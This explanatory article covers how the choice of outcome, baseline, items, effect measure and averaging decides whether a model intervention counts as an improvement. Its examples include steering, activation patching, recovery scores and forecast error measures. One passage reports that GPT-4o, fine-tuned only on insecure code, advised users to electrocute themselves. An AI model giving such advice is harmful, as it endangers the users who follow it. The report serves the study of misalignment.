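# Measuring whether an intervention on a model actually made it better

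## What does it mean for an intervention to make a model better?

An intervention is a deliberate change to an existing model or to its output. Researchers may train the model further, alter its internal computations while it runs, rewrite a small part of it, or let a person correct its output. To find out whether the change helped, they score the model with and without it and compare the scores. This comparison depends on several choices, and two researchers who choose differently can look at the same outputs and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model improved.

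Some of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Others are much simpler, such as the statistical formulas companies use to forecast next month's sales.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The system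 then picks a token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A researcher can score an intervention by the logit of the right answer, by its probability, or by whether the right answer appears in the finished text.

### Four kinds of intervention

Training sets a language model's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed while the model runs. For each text it processes, the model computes intermediate numbers, called activations, from the weights and the text.

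Steering changes a model's activations but not its weights. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first to get a steering vector. They multiplied this vector by a number that sets its strength and added it to the activations while the model processed other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love.

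Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights by training it further on new examples. This can change the model's behavior on prompts very different from those examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to prompts unrelated to programming, including advising users to electrocute themselves.

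A weight edit has a narrower aim, which is to change one fact and nothing else. For example, GPT-2 XL outputs that the Space Needle is in Seattle. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes a small change to the weights of a single layer that makes the model output Paris instead.

A human correction changes a model's output but leaves the model itself unchanged. *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) studied a European maker of household products, where software forecast the next month's demand for each of 412 products and managers could revise a forecast if they knew something the software left out. They revised 69% of the forecasts. If the software forecast 10 units and a manager changed it to 20, the output is 20 with the intervention and 10 without it.

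### The five parts of a comparison

"Better" is shorthand for a comparison, and a complete comparison has five parts:

1. The outcome is what the researcher scores, such as whether an answer is right.
2. The baseline is what the changed model competes with. Usually this is the unchanged model, sometimes a cheaper alternative such as a prompt.
3. The items are the units on which the researcher scores the model: questions, prompts, or forecasts for one month.
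4. The effect measure is the formula that turns the scores with and without the intervention into one number, such as a difference or a ratio.
5. The averaging is the rule that turns results on many items into one result, including how much weight each item has.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a treatment effect, which can be negative, zero or positive, from "uplift", a common word in AI research that implies improvement.

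Clinical trials use a similar list. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes a treatment effect as a comparison with "what would have happened to the same subjects under alternative treatment". Trial planners have to specify the treatment and its alternative, the patients, the variable to measure, how to summarize it across patients, and how to handle events such as a patient stopping the drug halfway. A patient can't both take and not take a drug at the same time, so the comparison has to come from other patients or other times. Language models should be easier to test in this respect, because the same question can be run with and without the intervention.

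*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) applies the same thinking to decisions such as which data to train on or which prompt template to use. It defines the effect of choosing option a over option a′ as E[Y(a) − Y(a′)], the expected difference in the outcome Y. This formula already settles two of the five parts. The minus sign makes the effect measure a difference rather than a ratio, and the E denotes an ordinary average, in which each item counts in proportion to how often it occurs.

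### One intervention, six verdicts

Suppose a team builds a steering vector that should make a model answer factual questions more accurately. The team tests it on 500 questions, with these (invented) results:

| Topic | Questions | Wrong answers, unchanged model | Wrong answers, steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 400 | 160 (40%) | 140 (35%) |
| Medicine | 100 | 4 (4%) | 12 (12%) |
| All | 500 | 164 (32.8%) | 152 (30.4%) |

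The team reports that the error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points. The vector made the model better. We can change one part of the comparison at a time and leave the other four as they were.

The first step in judging whether an intervention made a model better is to choose the outcome that matters. That might be the number of wrong answers given without any sign of doubt, because those mislead users most. If the unchanged model gave 60 such answers and the steered model gave 90, the steering vector made the model worse on this outcome.

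Whether the vector made the model better also depends on the baseline. A colleague removes the vector and instead adds a line to the prompt telling the model to check its answer. The prompted model makes 140 mistakes and the steered model makes 152, so the steered model is worse than this baseline.

The comparison also depends on which items are in the test. If the test had contained 100 history questions and 400 medical ones, with the same error rates within each topic, the unchanged model would have made 40 + 16 = 56 mistakes and the steered model 35 + 48 = 83.

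The team could have measured the effect as relative error, which is the error after the intervention divided by the baseline error. Values below 1 mean improvement. The relative error is 140/160 = 0.875 for history and 12/4 = 3 for medicine. History supplies 80% of the questions and medicine 20%, so the average is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.30. A geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and transforms back, gives 1.12. Both are above 1, so by either average the vector made the model worse.

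Finally, we could go back to differences but weight each topic equally, on the grounds that a user with a medical question matters as much as one with a history question. The error rate fell by 5 points in history and rose by 8 in medicine, so on average it rose by 1.5 points.

None of these choices is a mistake. The vector helps with history and hurts with medicine, and changing the items, effect measure or averaging changes how much each topic counts. On a single item, if the number of errors falls, the difference is below 0 and the ratio is below 1, so the choice of effect measure can't change the direction of the result. The same is true of the totals in the table, where 152/164 is 0.93, an improvement. As long as the outcome, baseline and items stay the same, switching between the usual effect measures or weights can reverse the verdict only if at least two items moved in opposite directions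 and the two averages weight them differently.

Published evaluations make the same five choices, though often without spelling them out. Domingues and colleagues do spell them out in EMERGE, their benchmark for the kind of spreading misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues found:

- Their outcome is the share of coherent answers that a judge, itself a language model, scores below 30 on a scale where 100 is faultless.
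- Their main baseline is the same model before fine-tuning. For twelve of their thirteen training datasets they add another, a copy of the model that they trained on the same prompts with harmless answers.
- They draw the items from a pool of 3,202, drop any that overlap with the subject of the training data, and put the same remaining items to the model before and after.
- Their effect measure adjusts each change for how common the behaviour was to begin with.
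- They count every item equally within a behaviour, because an average over subsets would give small and noisy subsets too much weight.

They took this care because earlier studies used different questions, judges and thresholds, so a reader could not easily tell whether a difference between two reported rates came from the training or the measurement.

### Sign reversal and rank reversal

A sign reversal occurs when an intervention helps according to one measure and harms according to another. The invented steering vector is one example. A real one appears in the data of Davydenko and Fildes, where the managers' corrections made forecasts worse when measured by average percentage error but 10% better when measured by an average of relative errors.

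A rank reversal occurs when two measures disagree about which of two interventions is better. Suppose the team builds another vector that cuts history mistakes from 160 to 156 and medical mistakes from 4 to 1. The original vector is better by the total reduction in mistakes, 12 against 7, but the new one is clearly better by average relative error, 0.83 against 1.30.

Rank reversals are harder to rule out, because they can occur even when both interventions help everywhere. Suppose the team repairs the original vector so that medical mistakes fall from 4 to 3. The vector now removes 21 mistakes in total, three times as many as its rival, but its average relative error is 0.85, still slightly worse than the rival's. So a researcher who has checked that nothing got worse can be confident that an intervention helped, but may still not know whether it was the best one to pick.

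### Three questions in one score

Even with all five parts fixed, a single score can combine the answers to three different questions: whether the target behaviour changed, whether anything else got worse, and whether the result is more useful than the alternative that takes the fewest resources.

In one experiment, Turner and colleagues steered OPT, an openly available language model, to write less toxic text. Its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8, so the text read less naturally. A prompting baseline from earlier work scored 0.200 on toxicity, well above the steered model. Comparing only the toxicity scores with and without steering would have missed both the loss of fluency and the advantage over prompting.

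The loss of fluency is a side effect, meaning a change in a behaviour that the researchers were not trying to alter. Side effects need not be bad. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) treats their size and direction as separate things to predict, since steering towards one behaviour may amplify or suppress another.

Researchers sometimes combine the target and the side effects into one score, which can go up even when the side effects are severe. Meng and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning, among other methods, as a way to insert a single false fact into GPT-J, another open model. The fine-tuned model preferred the new fact in 100% of cases, still preferred it in 96.6% when the prompt was reworded, and kept the correct facts about similar subjects in only 10.3%. The untouched model scored 16.3%, 18.6% and 83.0% on the same three measures. Meng and colleagues combined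 the measures with a harmonic mean, an average that a single low value drags down, and the fine-tuned model still came out slightly ahead, at 25.5 against 23.6. By this score the edit improved GPT-J, but few people who wanted to use the model for anything else would agree, because it now got about nine in ten of the facts about similar subjects wrong.

Usefulness needs a different baseline from the other two questions. The unchanged model is the natural comparison for checking whether the target moved or something else broke. But usefulness depends on the available alternatives, including a better prompt, which, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, leaves the weights unchanged. An intervention can hit its target and do no damage but still not be worth the trouble, because adding a sentence to the prompt would have done the same. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues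 (2026) scored target and side effects separately for 23 methods, and no form of activation steering beat prompting on the balance of the two.

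## Why can the choice of scale change the answer?

Suppose one team fine-tunes a weak model and its accuracy on a test rises from 50% to 60%. Another team fine-tunes a strong model, and its accuracy on the same test rises from 90% to 95%. Which team's intervention did more? That depends on the effect measure. If p₀ is the accuracy before and p₁ the accuracy after, the usual candidates are:

| Effect measure | Formula | Weak model, 50% to 60% | Strong model, 90% to 95% |
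|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | p₁ − p₀ | 10 points | 5 points |
| Ratio of accuracies | p₁ / p₀ | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| Ratio of errors | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Change in log-odds | logarithm of the odds ratio | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The weak model improved more when measured by the difference or the ratio of accuracies. But the strong model lost half of its errors and the weak model only a fifth, so the strong model improved more when measured by the ratio of errors. It also improved more on the odds ratio and the log-odds.

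The odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. An accuracy of 50% means odds of 1, 90% means 9 and 95% means 19. The odds ratio equals the ratio of accuracies divided by the ratio of errors (for the weak model, 1.20/0.80 = 1.5). When accuracy is close to 100%, the ratio of accuracies can hardly change, so the odds ratio depends mostly on the ratio of errors.

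Both rankings can be useful. Over 1,000 questions, the weak model's improvement produces 100 more right answers, and the strong model's produces 50. But if a task requires answering 20 such questions without a mistake, and mistakes are independent, the strong model's success rate rises from 12% to 36%, while the weak model still fails practically every time.

### How a new scale can flip the sign

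An improvement on a single item is an improvement whether you measure it as a difference, a ratio or a change in log-odds, because all three increase with the final probability. For the same reason, two interventions that start from the same baseline on the same item rank in the same order on all three scales. The two teams' ranking could reverse only because their models started from different baselines.

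Averages don't have this protection. Suppose a model gives the right answers to two questions these probabilities:

| | Probability before | Probability after | Log-odds before | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| Question B | 0.98 | 0.999 | 3.89 | 6.91 |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1.95 | 3.25 |

The mean probability fell while the mean log-odds rose because the two averages weight the questions differently. A change of 0.01 in probability corresponds to a change of about 0.04 in log-odds on question A and about 1.6 on question B, so averaging the log-odds amounts to averaging the probabilities with question B counted 39 times as heavily as question A. Near a probability p, a small change in probability changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. That factor is 4 at 0.5, 51 at 0.98 and 1,001 at 0.999, so an average of log-odds depends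 mostly on items where the model is nearly certain, whether it is right or wrong.

Whether the model is better depends on how often people ask each question. Its chance of a mistake on question B fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000, which is a big improvement if people ask that question constantly. But someone who asks each question once should expect more wrong answers than before.

### Probability against logit difference

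The same choice comes up in activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to find which part of the model produces a behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researchers save its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes an altered prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted one, except that the researchers overwrite one component's activations with those from the clean run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component probably matters for recalling the fact.

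The effect of the patch is the change from the corrupted run to the patched run. On the probability scale, this is the rise in the probability of "Paris". On the logit-difference scale, it is the rise in the difference between the "Paris" and "Rome" logits. Softmax makes the difference between two logits equal to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the logit difference is the log-odds of "Paris" against "Rome".

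Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice mattered in GPT-2 XL, a very small model by today's standards. Meng and colleagues had concluded that the model recalls a fact mainly at the last token of the subject (the landmark, in this example). They had measured effects as changes in probability and corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the subject. Zhang and Nanda put together 145 pairs of prompts and patched the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, at every token position. They added up the effects over all layers, then divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last token matters more.

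| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Another subject in its place | 4.33 | 1.22 |

Under noise, the last token matters more than the middle tokens when measured by probability, but less when measured by logit difference. This reversal calls for some caution because noise doesn't produce a natural wrong answer such as "Rome", so Zhang and Nanda had to take the wrong answer from the prompts with swapped subjects. They also suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, and they recommend swapping subjects instead. With swapped subjects, both ratios are above 1, and the two measures differ only in how much more the last token matters.

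Measuring effects in probability can also hide harmful components, because probability can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda showed this in GPT-2 small with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had found two attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that make the model worse at this. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, so a harmful head had to score −0.027 or lower. One of the two scored −0.022, so they missed it. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability dropped to 0.0005 and they missed both heads. They still found both when they used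 logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally trust the logit difference most, mainly because a transformer, the type of network behind these language models, adds up the outputs of its components. A component can therefore easily raise the logit difference by a fixed amount, whatever the other components do, but it can't easily do the same to a probability. They note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

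The choice of scale can change how important each component looks. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers and "Rome" leads by 5 logits. Four components then act one after another, each adding 2 logits in favour of "Paris". The logit difference goes from −5 to −3, −1, 1 and 3, so each component gets equal credit. The probability of "Paris" rises by 4, 22, 46 and 22 percentage points, so on that scale the third component looks about eleven times as important as the first. But whichever component acted third would have got the 46 points.

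Heimersheim and Nanda also like the logit difference because it is specific. If a component raises the logits of all names equally, the probability of "Mary" goes up, but the difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits doesn't change. A researcher studying how the model picks between the two names can then ignore that component.

Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that the logit difference can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. The corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only breaks the model can look helpful. Suppose the wrong answer, "Rome", leads by 4 logits in the corrupted run, and a patch damages the model so badly that every token becomes equally likely. The logit difference rises from −4 to 0, although the model now outputs gibberish. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the two answers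 separately and computing several metrics, which takes little extra work once the model has run.

Some recent studies also report probability. *Beyond Patching* (2026) includes the difference between the two answers' probabilities for tasks where logits can mislead, for example because neighbouring tokens absorb much of the probability. The logit difference depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so for a given ratio it is the same whether the answers share 90% of the probability or 0.1%. The probability difference, which lies between −1 and 1, also depends on that total.

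The choice of metric doesn't always matter. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied weights, rather than activations, from a model trained to follow instructions into the same model before that training. They scored each copied component by the similarity between the model's activations and an internal direction associated with following the instruction, and separately by KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens are from those of the trained model. In Llama-3.1-8B, on the task of writing in capital letters, the top 20 attention heads and top 200 neurons were largely the same under both scores. That is reassuring, but it comes from one model and one task, which was among six that Sun and colleagues had selected because the internal direction worked well on them. They also didn't compare the probability of a single answer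 or the logit difference, so the result doesn't resolve the disagreement that Zhang and Nanda found.

### Recovery scores and small denominators

A rise of 2 logits may be a lot for one prompt and little for another. To compare prompts, researchers often divide the effect of a patch by the gap it could have closed:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, recovery is 4/8 = 50%. The formula works for any score. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applies it to several metrics, and Sun and colleagues use it to measure the share of an accuracy gap that steering closes. A reader who sees "50% recovery" therefore still needs to know which scale it was computed on.

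Recovery can be misleading when the clean and corrupted scores are close together. Suppose that on another prompt the logit difference is 0.6 in the clean run, 0.5 in the corrupted run and 0.9 in the patched run. Recovery is 0.4/0.1 = 400%, even though the patch shifted the logit difference only a tenth as much as on the first prompt. The average over both prompts is 225%. If the clean score had been 0.4 instead of 0.6, the denominator would have been −0.1, recovery on that prompt −400%, and the average −175%, although the patch would still have raised the logit difference from 0.5 to 0.9. Dividing by a negative number reverses order, so normalizing can change the sign of the effect even on a single prompt.

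*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge whether two texts have the same author. One type of model gave right and wrong matches such similar scores that tiny changes became enormous percentages. The paper therefore moves percentage recovery to the appendix, and its main text reports only how often the patched model still ranked the right match above the wrong one.

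Other researchers keep the percentage and try to limit the damage:

- **Averaging first.** *Reason to Rote* (2025) averages the scores over all prompts and only then forms the ratio. For the two prompts above this gives 54% or 56%, depending on the clean score, instead of 225% or −175%. The price is that prompts with a large gap count for more.
- **Clipping.** *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1, and counts recovery as 0 if the gap is smaller than a millionth. This removes the huge values, but the gap still varies between cases and can be negative. The study therefore cautions that lower recovery in one group of cases is not direct evidence of a weaker mechanism there.
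- **Checking the gaps.** *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) leaves the scores unclipped and reports that no sample had a gap below a millionth. This rules out division by almost exactly zero and little else. A gap of 0.01 would pass, and a shift of 1 would then count as 10,000% recovery. It is more informative to give the typical gap, as *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) does: 10 to 13 logits on average.
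- **Repeating the analysis without small gaps.** *SPACE* (2026), a study of memory in models that process streaming video, compares its method with a simpler one by a recovery score. The advantage was 0.0150 on all the data. With three increasingly strict minimum gaps it was 0.0145, 0.0276 and 0.0322. The direction held up, but the size more than doubled.

The order of averaging and dividing affects published results too. Interpretability researchers score a circuit, a set of model components that together perform a task, by how much of the full model's behaviour it reproduces. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined the circuit for the "John and Mary" sentences and found that its score depended on whether averaging or dividing came first. Some prompts scored far above 100% or below 0%. The circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual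 prompts.

A score can be far above 100% even when the denominator isn't small. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit whose logit difference was 3.48 times that of the full model. According to the study, this is likely because the circuit left out many components that lower the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this an unsolved problem, since a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to restore all of the full model's performance.

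### What a threshold discards

Accuracy measures only whether an answer is right, not how close the model came. In the example with four components, only the third changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", so the other three have no effect on accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against such scores when searching for components, but find them more suitable for confirming a finished hypothesis, since we ultimately care whether the model gets the question right.

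Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a graded and a thresholded score side by side. They tried to make GPT-2 small complete the "John and Mary" sentences with the wrong name. Their graded score was the fractional logit difference decrease:

1 − (logit difference with the patch) / (logit difference without it)

At 0% nothing has changed, at 100% the two names are tied, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name. The thresholded score, interchange accuracy, was the share of patches after which the model predicted the wrong name.

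One patch, which changed an MLP layer's activations along a single direction, scored 46.7% on the graded measure and 4.2% on the thresholded one. The two scores are compatible. Without a patch, the average logit difference was about 3.5, so the right name was about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Cutting that difference by 46.7% still leaves the right name about six times as probable, so the wrong name rarely becomes the more probable of the two.

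Makelov and colleagues tested eleven patches, and the two scores ranked them in the same order, apart from ties. The threshold discards differences between the tied patches. Three patches had an interchange accuracy of 0.0%, but their graded scores were 2.2%, 0% and −8%. The negative score means that the patch slightly strengthened the right answer.

They prefer the graded score because models often spread a task over several components. Three components that each shift the logit difference by half would reliably change the answer together, though none would alone. Yet they conclude that the direction with 46.7% is misleading, because patching it changes the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for this task. Patching the layer's entire activation gave the −8%. A researcher who looked only at the 4.2% would have rightly dismissed this direction, but for the wrong reason.

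A thresholded score can also count damage as success, because damaging a model may also change its answer. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) gave models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and used patches to change the answer. The paper counted a change only if "dog" and "cat" still had a combined probability of at least 0.30. With this condition, random vectors changed only about 2% of the answers.

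Thavarasa and Sukumar also report recovery. In Gemma-3-12B, patching a group of ten attention heads gave a recovery of 0.58 and changed 91% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues found a similar recovery, 46.7%, but only 4.2% of the answers changed. Similar recoveries can go with such different shares of changed answers because the two papers use different denominators. Thavarasa and Sukumar define full recovery as reaching the logit difference of the prompt they copied from. If the model is equally confident on both prompts, the two answers tie at about 0.5, so 0.58 is just past the tie. On Makelov and colleagues' scale the tie is at 100%, so 46.7% is less than halfway there.

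## How should relative errors be calculated and averaged?

Recovery scores become unreliable when the gap in the denominator is small. People who evaluate forecasts have a similar problem. To compare forecasts for products that sell by the thousand with forecasts for products that sell by the dozen, they divide each error by another quantity, which is sometimes close to zero. They have proposed a series of error measures, most of them meant to fix a fault in an earlier one.

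The invented figures below are enough to compare the main methods. Software forecasts sales of two products, and managers correct the forecasts. The company counts shampoo in bottles and razors in boxes of 100.

| | Actual sales | Software forecast | Corrected forecast | Software error | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo, March | 1,000 | 900 | 960 | 100 | 40 |
| Shampoo, April | 800 | 900 | 880 | 100 | 80 |
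| Razors, March | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Razors, April | 40 | 30 | 38 | 10 | 2 |

### Mean absolute error

If y is the actual value and f the forecast, the mean absolute error is the average distance between them:

MAE = mean of |y − f|

The corrections lower the MAE from 55 to 35.5, an improvement of 35%. All of the improvement comes from shampoo, because the total error on razors rose slightly, from 20 boxes to 22. Even if the managers had tripled the software's error on razors in both months, the MAE would still have fallen to 45.

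MAE is also scale-dependent, which means that changing the units can change the conclusion drawn from the same forecasts. If the company counted razors singly instead of in boxes, every razor error would be 100 times larger, and the corrections would raise MAE from 550 to 580.

Squaring the errors before averaging makes the problem worse. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) describes a forecasting competition with 1,001 series, in which one method looked the most accurate because it had the lowest root mean square error (RMSE). Chatfield later showed that five of the series had dominated the RMSE rankings.

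Scale dependence can be useful, though. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) points out that a business may well want the best forecasts for its best-selling products. It then needs to choose the unit it cares about, which may be dollars rather than boxes.

### Percentage errors reward low forecasts

The mean absolute percentage error gets rid of the units by dividing each error by the actual value:

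MAPE = mean of 100 × |y − f| / y

Now it makes no difference whether the company counts razors singly or in boxes. But the corrections raise MAPE from 36.9% to 54.8%, so by this measure they made the forecasts worse. The managers reduced the percentage error on three of the four forecasts, but the error on the fourth, for razors in March, rose from 100% to 200%, mainly because the company sold so few razors that month. If it had sold none, the percentage error would be undefined.

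The median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) uses the middle value instead of the mean, and falls from 18.8% to 7.5%. It would still be 7.5% if the managers had forecast 3,000 boxes of razors for March instead of 30. A median is robust to extreme percentages because it doesn't depend on the size of the worst errors, even when those errors did real damage.

A less obvious fault of MAPE is that it favors forecasts that are too low. When sales can't be negative, a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any percentage. Davydenko and Fildes use an example from Kolassa and Schutz in which sales are equally likely to take any value between 10 and 50. The best forecast by absolute error is 30, but 22 has a better MAPE.

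To see why, suppose you raise the forecast slightly. The absolute error grows whenever sales turn out below the forecast and shrinks by the same amount whenever they turn out above it. The best forecast therefore has equal chances on both sides, which puts it at 30. With percentage errors, the same small change counts for 1/y as much, so it matters five times more when sales are 10 than when they are 50. The best forecast f now has equal total *weight* on both sides. Adding up 1/y from 10 to f gives ln(f/10), and adding it up from f to 50 gives ln(50/f). Setting these equal gives

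f² = 10 × 50 = 500, so f ≈ 22.4

Moving the forecast from 30 to 22.4 lowers the expected MAPE from 44% to 38% but raises the expected MAE from 10 to 11.5. An intervention that only made every forecast too low would therefore look like an improvement by MAPE.

This also happens with real forecasts. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* compares ways of combining analysts' stock price forecasts into one. Methods that always produced a forecast below the mean or median generally scored better on percentage errors.

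Changing the denominator doesn't necessarily help. If we divide by the forecast instead of the actual value, the best forecast in the example becomes about 36, because a high forecast now increases its own denominator. In *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, Tofallis recommends the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value. Averaging the absolute value of this logarithm makes the best forecast 30 again, but the measure is still undefined for months without sales.

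### Dividing by the baseline's error

A percentage error of 20% may be excellent for a product with erratic sales and poor for one that sells the same amount every month. To allow for this, Armstrong and Collopy proposed dividing the error by the error of a simple baseline on the same item. Their baseline was the random walk, or naive forecast, which uses the last value as the forecast for the next one. If the actual value is 115, the method's forecast is 120 and the naive forecast is 105, the relative absolute error is 5/10 = 0.5.

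For our managers, the natural baseline is the software. Their relative errors are 0.4 and 0.8 for shampoo and 2 and 0.2 for razors. The geometric mean relative absolute error, or GMRAE, is the geometric mean of these ratios:

GMRAE = exp(mean of ln(|error| / |baseline error|))

Here it is 0.60, an improvement of 40%. Low sales no longer cause trouble, because actual sales have dropped out of the denominator.

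Armstrong and Collopy also checked how consistent the measures were. They split economic data into small samples, ranked up to 13 forecasting methods on each, and compared the rankings across samples. The average correlation between rankings was 0.20 for RMSE, 0.50 for MAPE and 0.53 for GMRAE. GMRAE's small advantage over MAPE came entirely from annual data, while MAPE was clearly more consistent on quarterly data.

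They found that the measures often disagreed on small samples, but much less on larger ones. For annual data, the average correlation between two measures' rankings rose from 0.34 with 18 series to 0.68 with 90. So when two measures disagree about a handful of items, chance may be part of the reason.

### Arithmetic or geometric mean?

Suppose an intervention halves the error on one product and doubles it on another. The relative errors are 1/2 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the intervention seems to have made forecasts 25% worse. If we instead take the changed forecasts as the baseline and undo the intervention, the relative errors are 2 and 1/2, and their mean is again 1.25. Undoing the intervention also seems to make forecasts 25% worse, but both can't be true. The geometric mean is √(1/2 × 2) = 1 in both directions, which indicates no change on average.

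Fleming and Wallace argued for the geometric mean in 1986, in an article about comparing computer speeds. Engineers ran several programs on each machine, divided the times by those of a reference machine and averaged the ratios. With an arithmetic mean, the ranking of the machines can depend on which one is the reference. The geometric mean of ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so the reference cancels out when you compare two machines and doesn't affect their ranking.

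Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". The evidence was a table from Fleming and Wallace's own article, which gives the time each processor needs for two programs:

| Processor | Time for the first program (weight 0.6) | Time for the second program (weight 0.4) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
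|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 40 | 28 | 26.4 |
| Y | 10 | 80 | 38 | 23.0 |
| Z | 40 | 20 | 32 | 30.3 |

Processor Y takes the longest but has the best geometric mean. Smith argued that a computer is faster if it finishes the same work in less time, so the times should be added up before dividing by the reference. Fleming and Wallace agreed that raw times can be averaged arithmetically, but disagreed with Smith about what to do with ratios.

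The two answers can differ greatly. In another example from Smith's article, computer A takes 1 second to run one program and 1,000 to run another, while computer B takes 10 and 100. Their geometric means are equal, but B finishes both programs in 110 seconds and A in 1,001, so B is 9.1 times as fast. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to a computer design textbook, notes that two such computers would perform equally only if users ran the first program 100 times as often as the second.

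Smith's objection is convincing for computers because a second is worth the same whichever program uses it. Bottles of shampoo and boxes of razors have no such common unit, and adding their errors first would bring back the problem with MAE. If the errors share a unit worth adding, such as money lost or wrong answers, it seems better to add them before dividing. If they don't, and the aim is to describe the typical proportional change, the geometric mean at least gives an answer that doesn't depend on which forecast you call the baseline.

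### Lucky hits and large misses

GMRAE is the geometric mean of individual forecasts' relative absolute errors, which makes it very sensitive to errors near zero. A single perfect forecast makes the average zero, and a single perfect baseline forecast makes it infinite. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that a model can do badly almost everywhere and still win because of one nearly perfect result.

For example, suppose an intervention triples the baseline's error on nine forecasts and divides it by 100,000 on the tenth. GMRAE is 0.85, an improvement of 15%. Armstrong and Collopy reduced the effect of extreme ratios by replacing those below 0.01 with 0.01 and those above 10 with 10. With these limits, GMRAE in the example is 1.70, which indicates that the intervention made the forecasts worse. That is a better summary of the ten forecasts, although the limits are arbitrary.

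GMRAE also gives too little weight to large misses. Suppose a method has errors of 1, 1, 1 and 13, and the baseline has errors of 4, 4, 4 and 4. Both have a mean absolute error of 4, but the method's GMRAE is 0.47, which makes its errors look about half as large as the baseline's.

Davydenko and Fildes give a more realistic example. Method A's errors follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces mostly small errors and occasionally a very large one. Method B's errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance, 3. The methods are equally good by RMSE, but GMRAE with B as the baseline is about 0.69, so A looks better. If the variance of B's errors is reduced to 2.5, B is better by RMSE, but A still looks better by GMRAE, at 0.76.

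Whether that is wrong depends on how much large errors matter. In the equal-variance case, method A would also be better by MAE, by about 20%, so GMRAE has the right direction but exaggerates the size. But GMRAE can also show a large improvement when MAE shows none, as in the example with errors of 1, 1, 1 and 13.

### The case for scaled errors

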